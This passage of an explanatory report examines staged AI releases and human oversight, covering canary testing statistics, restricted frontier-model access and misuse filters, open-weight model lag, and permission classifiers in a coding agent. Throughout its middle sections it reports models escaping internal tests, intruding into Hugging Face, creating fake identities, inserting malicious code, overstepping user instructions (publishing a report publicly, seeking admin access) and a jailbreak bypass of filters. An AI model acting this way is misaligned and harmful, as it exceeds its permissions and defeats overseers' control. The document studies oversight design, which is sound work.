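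An early proxy measure, which changes soon and tends to move with the real harm, can take less work to measure. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials that measure an earlier outcome correlated with the one that matters. The office could count all refusals, right or wrong. If it normally refuses 20% of claims, the faulty update would raise that to 23%. Detecting the change would take about 1,140 claims, or 19 days at the 10% stage, but no clerk would have to check the decisions. However, total refusals may also rise because an update correctly refuses more ineligible claims, or stay level while it refuses the wrong people.

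Newer statistical methods account better for results that arrive late. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, estimate how many events would have occurred by a given date if everyone who had entered the test so far had received the new version, and how many if they had all received the old one. The estimates remain valid however often people check them. In their simulation, a new version produced results sooner but of lower value, so it looked better early on and worse later. They also applied the method to a real canary test for memory leaks, which may crash one device within minutes and another only after hours. They detected the increase in crashes almost immediately.

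The method helped there because some devices crashed early. It can show only what has happened so far, as Lindon and Kallus stress. At the benefits office, it would correctly show no difference in appeals during the first 30 days.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose an update occasionally cancels a claimant's existing payments. Under the *rule of three*, if *n* cases pass without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 cases without a failure, which is 50 days at full volume or 500 days at the 10% stage. A shadow run could collect them in 50 days without harming anyone, but checking them by hand would take about 10,000 hours. The shadow run is realistic only if a program can recognise the failure, for instance by searching for payments that the update would have ended without a recorded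 reason.

### Where small stages mislead

A canary release can miss faults if its first users don't represent the people who will use the system later. If the office starts with online claims because they are easiest to redirect, it won't detect a fault in how the update handles scanned paper forms. AI developers who choose their first users because they trust them face the same problem. Random selection helps, but faults that affect small groups are still hard to detect. If self-employed people make up 5% of claimants, only three of their claims a day reach the update at the 10% stage, and detecting a rise from 2% to 5% within that group would take 63 days.

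Some effects appear only at scale. KL and colleagues write that Meta's test environments cannot fully reproduce the size of the live system or the load it places on other services. At the benefits office, the appeals team might handle two extra cases a day during the canary but fall behind when there are 18 a day after full release.

The two groups can also affect each other, although Li and colleagues assume they don't. Google describes a case where the new version's response changes a user's next request, which then goes to the old version. Something similar could happen if the update wrongly refuses a claimant who applies again the following week. The old version may get the second claim and count the earlier refusal against the person. The control group's error rate would then rise, making the update look better by comparison.

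Changing data can damage the new version itself. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) considers models that an organisation retrains because incoming data have changed. The organisation then compares the old and new models while the data are still shifting, and the new model may have learned from the same corrupted records that prompted the retraining. This could happen to the office if it retrained its system on claims from a month when a form was missing a question.

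Changes can also bypass the stages. Google attributes most of its incidents to new software or new settings, so an organisation that stages only software leaves changes to settings uncontrolled. KL and colleagues recount that a routine change to network settings in October 2021 made all of Meta's services unreachable for six hours. AI systems may also change because a supplier updates the model automatically or because the model keeps learning from live data. Australia's guidance tells agencies to understand both kinds of change and consider options for switching them off. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends freezing a new version during its canary. If the version has to change, each changed version should normally start again as a new candidate, since the earlier tests covered a different system.

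The benefits office can freeze only the parts of the system it controls. If its supplier hosts the model and replaces it overnight, all 600 claims go to the new model the next morning, and the office may have no old version still running to compare it with.

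## Releasing a frontier model to selected groups first

The companies that build *frontier models*, the most capable AI models of their time, also release them in stages. In 2026 they have often started with groups they chose instead of a random share of users. They do so because, besides the accidents that worry the benefits office, they fear that somebody will deliberately use a model to break into computers or design a dangerous virus.

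Releasing a model to a random percentage of users does little to prevent deliberate misuse. If 1,000 of a company's 100 million users would use a new model for hacking, a random 1% release gives it to about ten of them, and one skilled attacker can break into many systems. Starting with people the company has vetted can keep the model away from all 1,000. But the company can't learn from vetted users how often, or in what ways, other people will misuse the model.

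### Who gets the model, and with which safeguards

A developer can widen access to a model in six steps. The last is to publish the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run a copy. A model released this way is *open-weight*.

| Step | What it can reveal | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Faults in long, everyday work | Access, within minutes |
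| Outside testers | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards that staff missed | Access, but not what testers have learned |
| Vetted organisations | How the model performs on real systems, and how much work it creates for others | Access, one organisation at a time |
| Paid access with filters | How strangers try to get round the filters, and how many harmless requests the filters block | Access, and the developer can tighten the filters |
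| General access | Rare faults and uses that nobody foresaw | Access, though many customers now depend on it |
| Published weights | What people do with a model they can alter | Nothing |

Taking back access doesn't undo what people have already done with the model. Developers also skip or merge release stages, and may give different groups the same model with different safeguards.

OpenAI made this kind of staging well known with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published a much smaller version, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. A survey conducted in the meantime found that readers considered the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of a version half its size, which OpenAI took as a reason to publish. The company also trained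 a program that recognised the model's text about 95% of the time, but judged that too low to rely on alone. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer science graduates had already published their own replica in August, so OpenAI no longer had sole control over the timing.

An absence of misuse after a delayed release could mean that the delay prevented it or that the model posed little danger. People raised the same doubt in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit thread where users asked whether the discussion of the new model was hype or marketing and brought up GPT-2.

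### Project Glasswing and the repair queue

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would give the model to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws before other developers' models gained the same abilities. Anthropic also wanted time to build filters against misuse, which it planned to try first on a less dangerous model.

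Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to such projects and knew of patches for 97, according to dashboard figures relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers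 patched about three. At that pace maintainers would need almost four years to clear the queue, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. About 28,000 other possible flaws had yet to be checked or reported.

In its May update, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By contrast, businesses that used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses being able to fix their own code without waiting for a volunteer. Glasswing's restricted access therefore seems to have helped organisations with engineers to spare, but to have done little for projects that already had more reports than they could handle.

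Outsiders have also questioned the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic refused to release details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the data after about five months for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If the maintainers are right, Anthropic overstated the severity of what the model found, and the unpatched flaws are less dangerous than Claude's ratings suggest.

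### One model with two sets of filters

Anthropic's second aim was to build better filters. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2 June 2026) stated that neither the company nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. On 9 June, Anthropic said its new safeguards were robust enough and released the model to the public.

Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Fable 5 has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at *distillation*, which means training a competing model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic also planned a version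 for selected biologists that would keep those classifiers but drop the ones for biology and chemistry.

Early tests of the filters were encouraging but incomplete. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal *jailbreak*, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. In Anthropic's own test, Fable made no progress on cyberattack tasks, but the testers didn't try to evade the filters. Three days after the launch, Perez recounts, the US government cited a demonstrated bypass in an order that led Anthropic to withdraw both models until the end of June. The filters developed during the two-month wait were good enough for a launch but needed repair almost immediately.

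The filters also have a drawback for honest users. Anthropic reported that they redirected fewer than 5% of sessions, but most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, went to the weaker model.

Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests, then deletes almost all of it. If a company discovers a break-in two months after it happened, the records that could link the break-in to the model will probably be gone.

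OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned a broad release but at first limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals.

### GPT-5.6 and the 30 days

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to partners that the government had approved, so that officials could test the model's security before a wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners and that officials approved access customer by customer.

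*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout but wrote that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The company also said that the strongest version, Sol, had not reached its own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

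The general launch followed about two weeks later, on 9 July, after officials had tested the model and talked to OpenAI's executives (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). A White House official denied to Axios that the administration had approved the launch, saying OpenAI didn't need approval (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The delay gave the government time to test, but outsiders can't judge whether it made anyone safer without knowing what the officials found and what OpenAI changed. Critics in Roytburg and Nolan's report object that the government has published no criteria for these decisions, so nobody outside can tell what a model must do to pass.

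Executive Order 14,409, which President Trump signed in early June, would make early government access more routine. It directs agencies to create a framework under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before wider release. Perez points out that the order expressly declines to authorise mandatory clearance. The framework did not exist when OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, so that delay is weak evidence of how well the framework would work.

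Thirty days is enough to run many tests of what a model can do. It helps defenders less, because the software industry usually allows 90 days between discovering a flaw and publishing it. It is also too short to catch faults that surface late, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 break-in, which Anthropic discovered only after about seven months.

### Internal use as the first stage

Before any of these releases, only the developer's own staff could use the model. Internal use seems the safest stage because no customer can misuse the model and the developer can watch it closely. It can also go on indefinitely. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily used an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it.

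A model can act on the outside world before any customer has access to it. The July intrusion into Hugging Face began in an internal OpenAI test, which the company ran with reduced safeguards, according to Perez. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes during internal testing. AISI, an outside tester, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

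In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, who described the models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources were anonymous, so their accounts can't show how common this view is, and they disagreed about whether the problem can be fixed. Their description is consistent with the incidents that the companies have disclosed.

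OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. That reply doesn't address the risk from models it already uses internally. Anthropic's spokesperson accepted the broader point: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

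Some people at AI companies suggest keeping future frontier models permanently internal. This would prevent misuse by customers, but it would leave the most capable models with the fewest outside observers.

### How much time defenders get

If defenders receive a model first, their head start lasts until attackers can get an equally capable one without filters. Open-weight models are an obvious source, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

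These models are not far behind closed models in general ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates their average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates it at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

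Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability matters more here, and it appears to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on scores from an index of cybersecurity tests. AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI later reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three simulated computer networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and 211 days after Glasswing began. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and Kimi took five.

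Glasswing's partners therefore had a head start of about seven months at most. It would have been shorter if anyone got round Fable's filters or found another developer's model with similar skills. Seven months is enough time to patch a flaw that takes two weeks, but not to clear a queue of flaws that would take almost four years. The queue held 4,458 flaws two days before Kimi's weights came out.

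A patch protects people only once they install it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. To use a head start well, developers have to deliver patches faster as well as find flaws faster.

### Why nobody can withdraw published weights

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it handles every request, so it can add a filter overnight, ban a customer or switch the model off. Moonshot had this control over Kimi K3.1 Pro from its release in October until it published the weights in November. Moonshot can still shut down its own service and publish a corrected version. But it can't delete the copies on other people's machines or make their owners accept the correction, so there is no upper limit on how long it could take to stop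 harm done with those copies.

Evidence of a dangerous ability is much less useful once a model's weights are public. If researchers discover one in a hosted model after six months, the developer can restrict the model that day, but with an open-weight model they can only warn people and strengthen defences. A developer therefore has to gather whatever evidence it wants before it publishes the weights. Moonshot allowed only weeks between releasing its model and publishing the weights, while OpenAI took nine months to publish GPT-2, a far weaker model.

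The same loss of control is one of the main attractions for users. If the benefits office ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no supplier could replace the model overnight. The office could return to an old version whenever it liked and keep claimants' files in the building. Customers of Fable 5 lost access in June because of a dispute between Anthropic and the government, which could not have cut them off from a model they had downloaded.

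AISI warns that nobody can recall open-weight models, but also says they allow private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research. Mozilla gives examples of needs that commercial developers had little reason to serve. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal.

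Releasing a model openly can also help defenders. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need the most advanced cybersecurity abilities, but by June it had admitted or invited only about 200 organisations to Glasswing. A volunteer who maintains a small project may never pass a vetting process, but can download Kimi today. An attacker can download it too, and needs to find only one flaw that the volunteer has not fixed.

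These arguments apply to different models. A cassava app doesn't need a model with frontier hacking skills, and a benefits office could use one that is a year old, so delaying publication of the strongest weights would leave most of the everyday benefits intact. The argument about defenders depends on having a strong model early, and the evidence on it is unsettled. Lambert (2026), who researches open models, returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after "Black October", a month in which a run of critical software flaws came to light. Lambert saw it as the point when AI's cybersecurity risks began to materialise, but also took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

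## Putting a person in a position to judge in time

Staged release limits who can use a system, but someone still has to judge what the system does once it is running. An organisation can give its overseer that job in three ways.

| Arrangement | What the overseer decides | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Whether one command, letter or payment may go ahead | Before every action | The questions are frequent and nearly always harmless |
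| Approve a plan | Whether the whole approach makes sense | Once, before work starts | The system may depart from the plan |
| Watch and interrupt | Whether to step in | At any time during the work | Harm may happen before anyone reacts |

Much of the evidence comes from programming agents, which record each request for permission and each answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode a classifier judges each action, and the user hears about it only if something goes wrong.

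### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two kinds of review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it.

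The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Adding a person behind the classifier would have helped very little. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, which would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. A person in that position would see far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully, but the experiment didn't test that.

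The task was artificial. Testers had no codebase of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a developer whose customer database is at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and the planted commands were obvious. Anthropic also commissioned the test of its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping.

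The classifier did worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions during employees' work. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Some cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so people working on their own projects do catch some of these mistakes.

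The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick filter that errs towards blocking. By Anthropic's figures, it missed 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags, which cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate. Neither stage receives the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors about consent. The classifier correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to, for example by interpreting "clean up" as permission to overwrite a project's history.

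A miss rate of 11% also poses a different risk in a classifier than in a group of testers, because testers make separate mistakes, while an attacker who finds one command that the classifier accepts may be able to use it against many customers. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for such commands. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

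### What users do with real prompts

Outside the experiment, Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Users' settings are more informative. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without the classifier, those users would often have had no review at all.

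Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June. A model graded how severe each harmful action was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are rates per flagged session, so they don't show how often each mode causes harm overall. If each mode had 10,000 sessions and the software flagged 100 manual ones and 300 automatic ones, these rates would mean about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful automatic ones. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which moves the riskiest work into the manual group when they follow that advice. The controlled experiment's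 evidence that people miss dangerous commands is therefore stronger than the session data's evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

### Approving the plan instead

Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single actions. People evidently engage more with a plan, which arrives once and shows what the agent is trying to achieve. But the 39% rate doesn't show how many dangerous plans people would catch. Users may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, and Anthropic reports no experiment that planted a dangerous step in one.

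A sound plan can still lead to a harmful action. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, somebody asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked both attempts. An overseer would have been right to approve "upload the report to the internal drive", but that approval would have given them no chance to judge the public upload. Plan approval therefore needs a second check that compares the agent's actions with the plan and alerts the overseer when they differ.

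### What more interruptions show

Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

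Anthropic reads this as a sign of active monitoring, and the users who interrupt must at least have been looking at the screen. Their reasons for interrupting are less reassuring about safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the study doesn't count those separately.

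An interruption rate can't measure oversight without a count of the harmful actions. Suppose two people each watch 100 turns, four of which contain a harmful action. If one interrupts nine times and catches one of the four, while the other interrupts five times and catches them all, the second is the better overseer despite interrupting less.

The rise has other explanations, several of which Anthropic lists. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more human input. New users start with a setting that asks for approval, so they can correct the agent by refusing an action instead of interrupting. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success on their hardest tasks doubled. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that the increase is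 small in absolute terms. Even experienced users leave 91% of turns uninterrupted.

Human involvement also appears to decrease as tasks become more complex. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a human took part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model used to classify the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a human when none was involved.

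A person can interrupt an agent only if they are present. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who runs three or four agents at once and checks on them when needed. He once left an agent working from ten at night until five in the morning, and could have interrupted it during those seven hours only if he had been awake.

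### Why people with a stop control don't use it

Two well-known tendencies make oversight harder. People become less vigilant when they monitor something that rarely needs them, and *automation bias* leads them to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. The testers' fall from 17% to 5% looks like a loss of vigilance, although boredom with a paid task could produce the same pattern.

An overseer whose attention has drifted also needs *takeover time*, which is the time it takes to look up, understand the situation and act. If a driver needs five seconds to take over from the software, a car at 110 km/h covers about 150 metres before they do. If designers assume that people need less time than they do, the system will be stopped too late.

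Boeing made an assumption of this kind about the 737 MAX, that pilots would take "immediate action" if an automatic system called MCAS wrongly pushed the plane's nose down. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by US accident investigators at the NTSB, Boeing tested pilots' responses in simulations that reproduced the nose-down movement but not the other effects of the faulty sensor that could set MCAS off. In the real failures, pilots also had a shaking control column and warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

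MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after a pilot corrected it. In the Lion Air crash of October 2018, which killed 189 people, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but their last few corrections were too small. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor MCAS was driving, and landed. In the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, which killed 157, the crew appear to have used the switches too. But the plane was still out of balance, so they had to keep applying force to hold it level. The flight data suggest that they reconnected the motor about half a minute before impact.

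The cutout switches worked, but the crews recognised the problem at different speeds, and in one case using the switches left the plane very hard to fly. The NTSB found that official guidance had let manufacturers assume crews would respond promptly, but had not given clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect that response. A test of how quickly a person overseeing an AI system responds should include all the alarms that a real failure would set off.

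Pilots who abandon too few landings have a different problem, because they usually know the rule and have time to follow it. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) states that about 4% of approaches are unstable. Only about 3% of those end in the required go-around, which is about 12 of the 400 unstable approaches in every 10,000.

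Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, used surveys of pilots and managers to find out why crews ignore the criteria for abandoning a landing, known as a go-around. Pilots considered the criteria unrealistic, managers seldom followed up when crews ignored them, and the industry had come to accept this. Some evidence supports the pilots' view. Just over half of the planes that ran off the runway on landing had made a fully stable approach, and crews reported that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome. When a rule requires people to stop in many harmless situations, they learn to ignore it in dangerous ones too.

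Blajev and Curtis also write that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They seem to have applied the share of runway accidents that a go-around would have avoided (83%) to all accidents during approach and landing (65% of the total), so the figure is rough at best. Their remedies are more persuasive. They recommend criteria that pilots find sensible, a blame-free review after each unstable landing, and automatic cockpit alerts, which they think could do more than any other single measure.

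Bystanders are under no such rule, and the two accidents on the escalator at Davis station show how differently they can behave. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that in February the escalator kept running for twenty minutes or more with a man trapped, and that about 12 people walked past him before somebody called emergency services after roughly 18 minutes. Perez adds that two others pulled at him briefly and moved on. These two evidently saw that he needed help but did not use the button.

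WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that in July a person just ahead of a fallen rider stopped the same escalator within about two minutes, and the rider escaped with a hand injury. Passers-by had also pressed the stop button during another entrapment in June, and the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports no injury in that case. The transit authority's campaign may have helped, but so may other factors. Footage of the first accident had been in the news since May, and the person who acted in July was on the escalator itself, whereas the passers-by in February were using a parallel staircase. An organisation that wants its staff to use a stop control should put it in front of somebody close to the work and make that person responsible for pressing it.

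### When requests arrive faster than answers

Even an attentive overseer will be late if too many other requests are ahead in the queue. Suppose ten people review an AI system's requests and spend three minutes on each. Together they can answer 200 an hour, which is enough for a normal load of 120. If something unusual happens and 400 requests arrive in one hour, at least 200 will still be waiting at the end of it.

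At the end of that hour 200 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait an hour. When the load returns to 120, the reviewers shorten the queue by 80 requests an hour and need 2.5 hours to clear it. Another 300 requests arrive in the meantime and also have to wait, so the busy hour delays about 700 requests in total.

The recovery time depends on how much spare capacity the reviewers normally have:

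| Normal load per hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Time to clear a backlog of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60% | 2.5 hours |
| 160 | 80% | 5 hours |
| 180 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 190 | 95% | 20 hours |

A busy team can fall behind even without a surge, because requests arrive at uneven intervals and some take longer than others. Under the standard formula for such queues, the average wait is about five seconds at 120 requests an hour and about five minutes at 190. If an agent acts fast and its overseer can only react after the fact, this wait adds to the time it takes to stop the agent.

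Reviewers could also prevent the backlog by spending 90 seconds on each request instead of three minutes. A manager who tracked only the length of the queue would see nothing wrong, even if the reviewers were approving almost everything.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and caused a surge in requests for human confirmation from Waymo's driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had just begun operating. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge created a backlog of requests, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

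According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first lights failed around noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition, which covers stops of two minutes or longer in which the car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

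The rest needed people to intervene, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve by hand. At least three got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted each stop as a separate car.

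Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported in February that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one worker for every 43 cars. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to give the ratio. That many workers may be enough when cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many cars ask at once. If 829 cars had each asked one question at the same time, and each answer took 30 seconds, all 70 workers would have needed about six minutes to answer them. By then, the first cars could have been waiting for help again at another traffic light without power.

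Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had five hours between when the first traffic signals went dark and the surge, though little had gone wrong in that time to prompt a decision. Treating each request separately may also have made the jam harder to clear. Stanford CIS observes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order.

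Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Cars in that region then don't need to send a request at each dark traffic light, a Waymo director told the hearing, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. One decision about the region replaces many decisions about single junctions, but a mistake in it affects every car there.

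### Asking less often, and halting when nobody answers

The benefits office could replace small decisions with larger ones in the same way. Suppose it normally refuses 120 claims a day and asks a clerk to approve each refusal, which takes six hours at three minutes each. If the clerk caught only 13.6% of the wrong refusals, the same share that Anthropic's testers caught, about 26 of the 30 caused by the faulty update would still go out every day.

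Instead, the office could ask a manager each morning whether to post the day's letters, and show the manager the total number of refusals and the results of a small audit. The total is the same early sign that the office could use during a canary release. The update's 18 extra refusals a day prove little on one day, because the total normally varies by about ten. Over a week, however, they add up to nearly five times the normal weekly variation, which nobody could notice by reading files one at a time. But a manager who wrongly says yes releases a whole day's letters.

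Some actions should still be approved individually, provided there are few of them. In Vorwerck's account, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto turns auto mode off when working on live infrastructure and checks each command by hand. A manager at Garner Health has told the software not to approve messages to other people. The benefits office might require individual approval only for cancelling someone's existing payments or passing a debt to the collection agency. It could also occasionally add a refusal it knows to be wrong to the cases its clerks review, as the experiment did with dangerous commands, to measure how many they catch.

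Spare capacity costs money, since reviewers who can absorb a surge will have free time on a normal day. The office can use that time for audits and drop them when the queue grows. It can also slow the system so that requests never arrive faster than people can answer them. A slower system delays correct decisions too, but it gives each reviewer the full three minutes.

Finally, the organisation has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request. Suppose the ten reviewers face their hour of 400 requests, and the software lets an action go ahead if nobody answers within ten minutes. About 170 of the 400 actions would proceed without review, during an hour when something unusual was happening. If the software halts unanswered actions instead, those 170 would remain undone.

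Under the 1898 railway rule book that Perez describes, a driver who heard a warning charge explode and then received no further signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal and halt. The auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar default. The agent stops and asks a person after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. If it is running with nobody to ask, the software ends the process.

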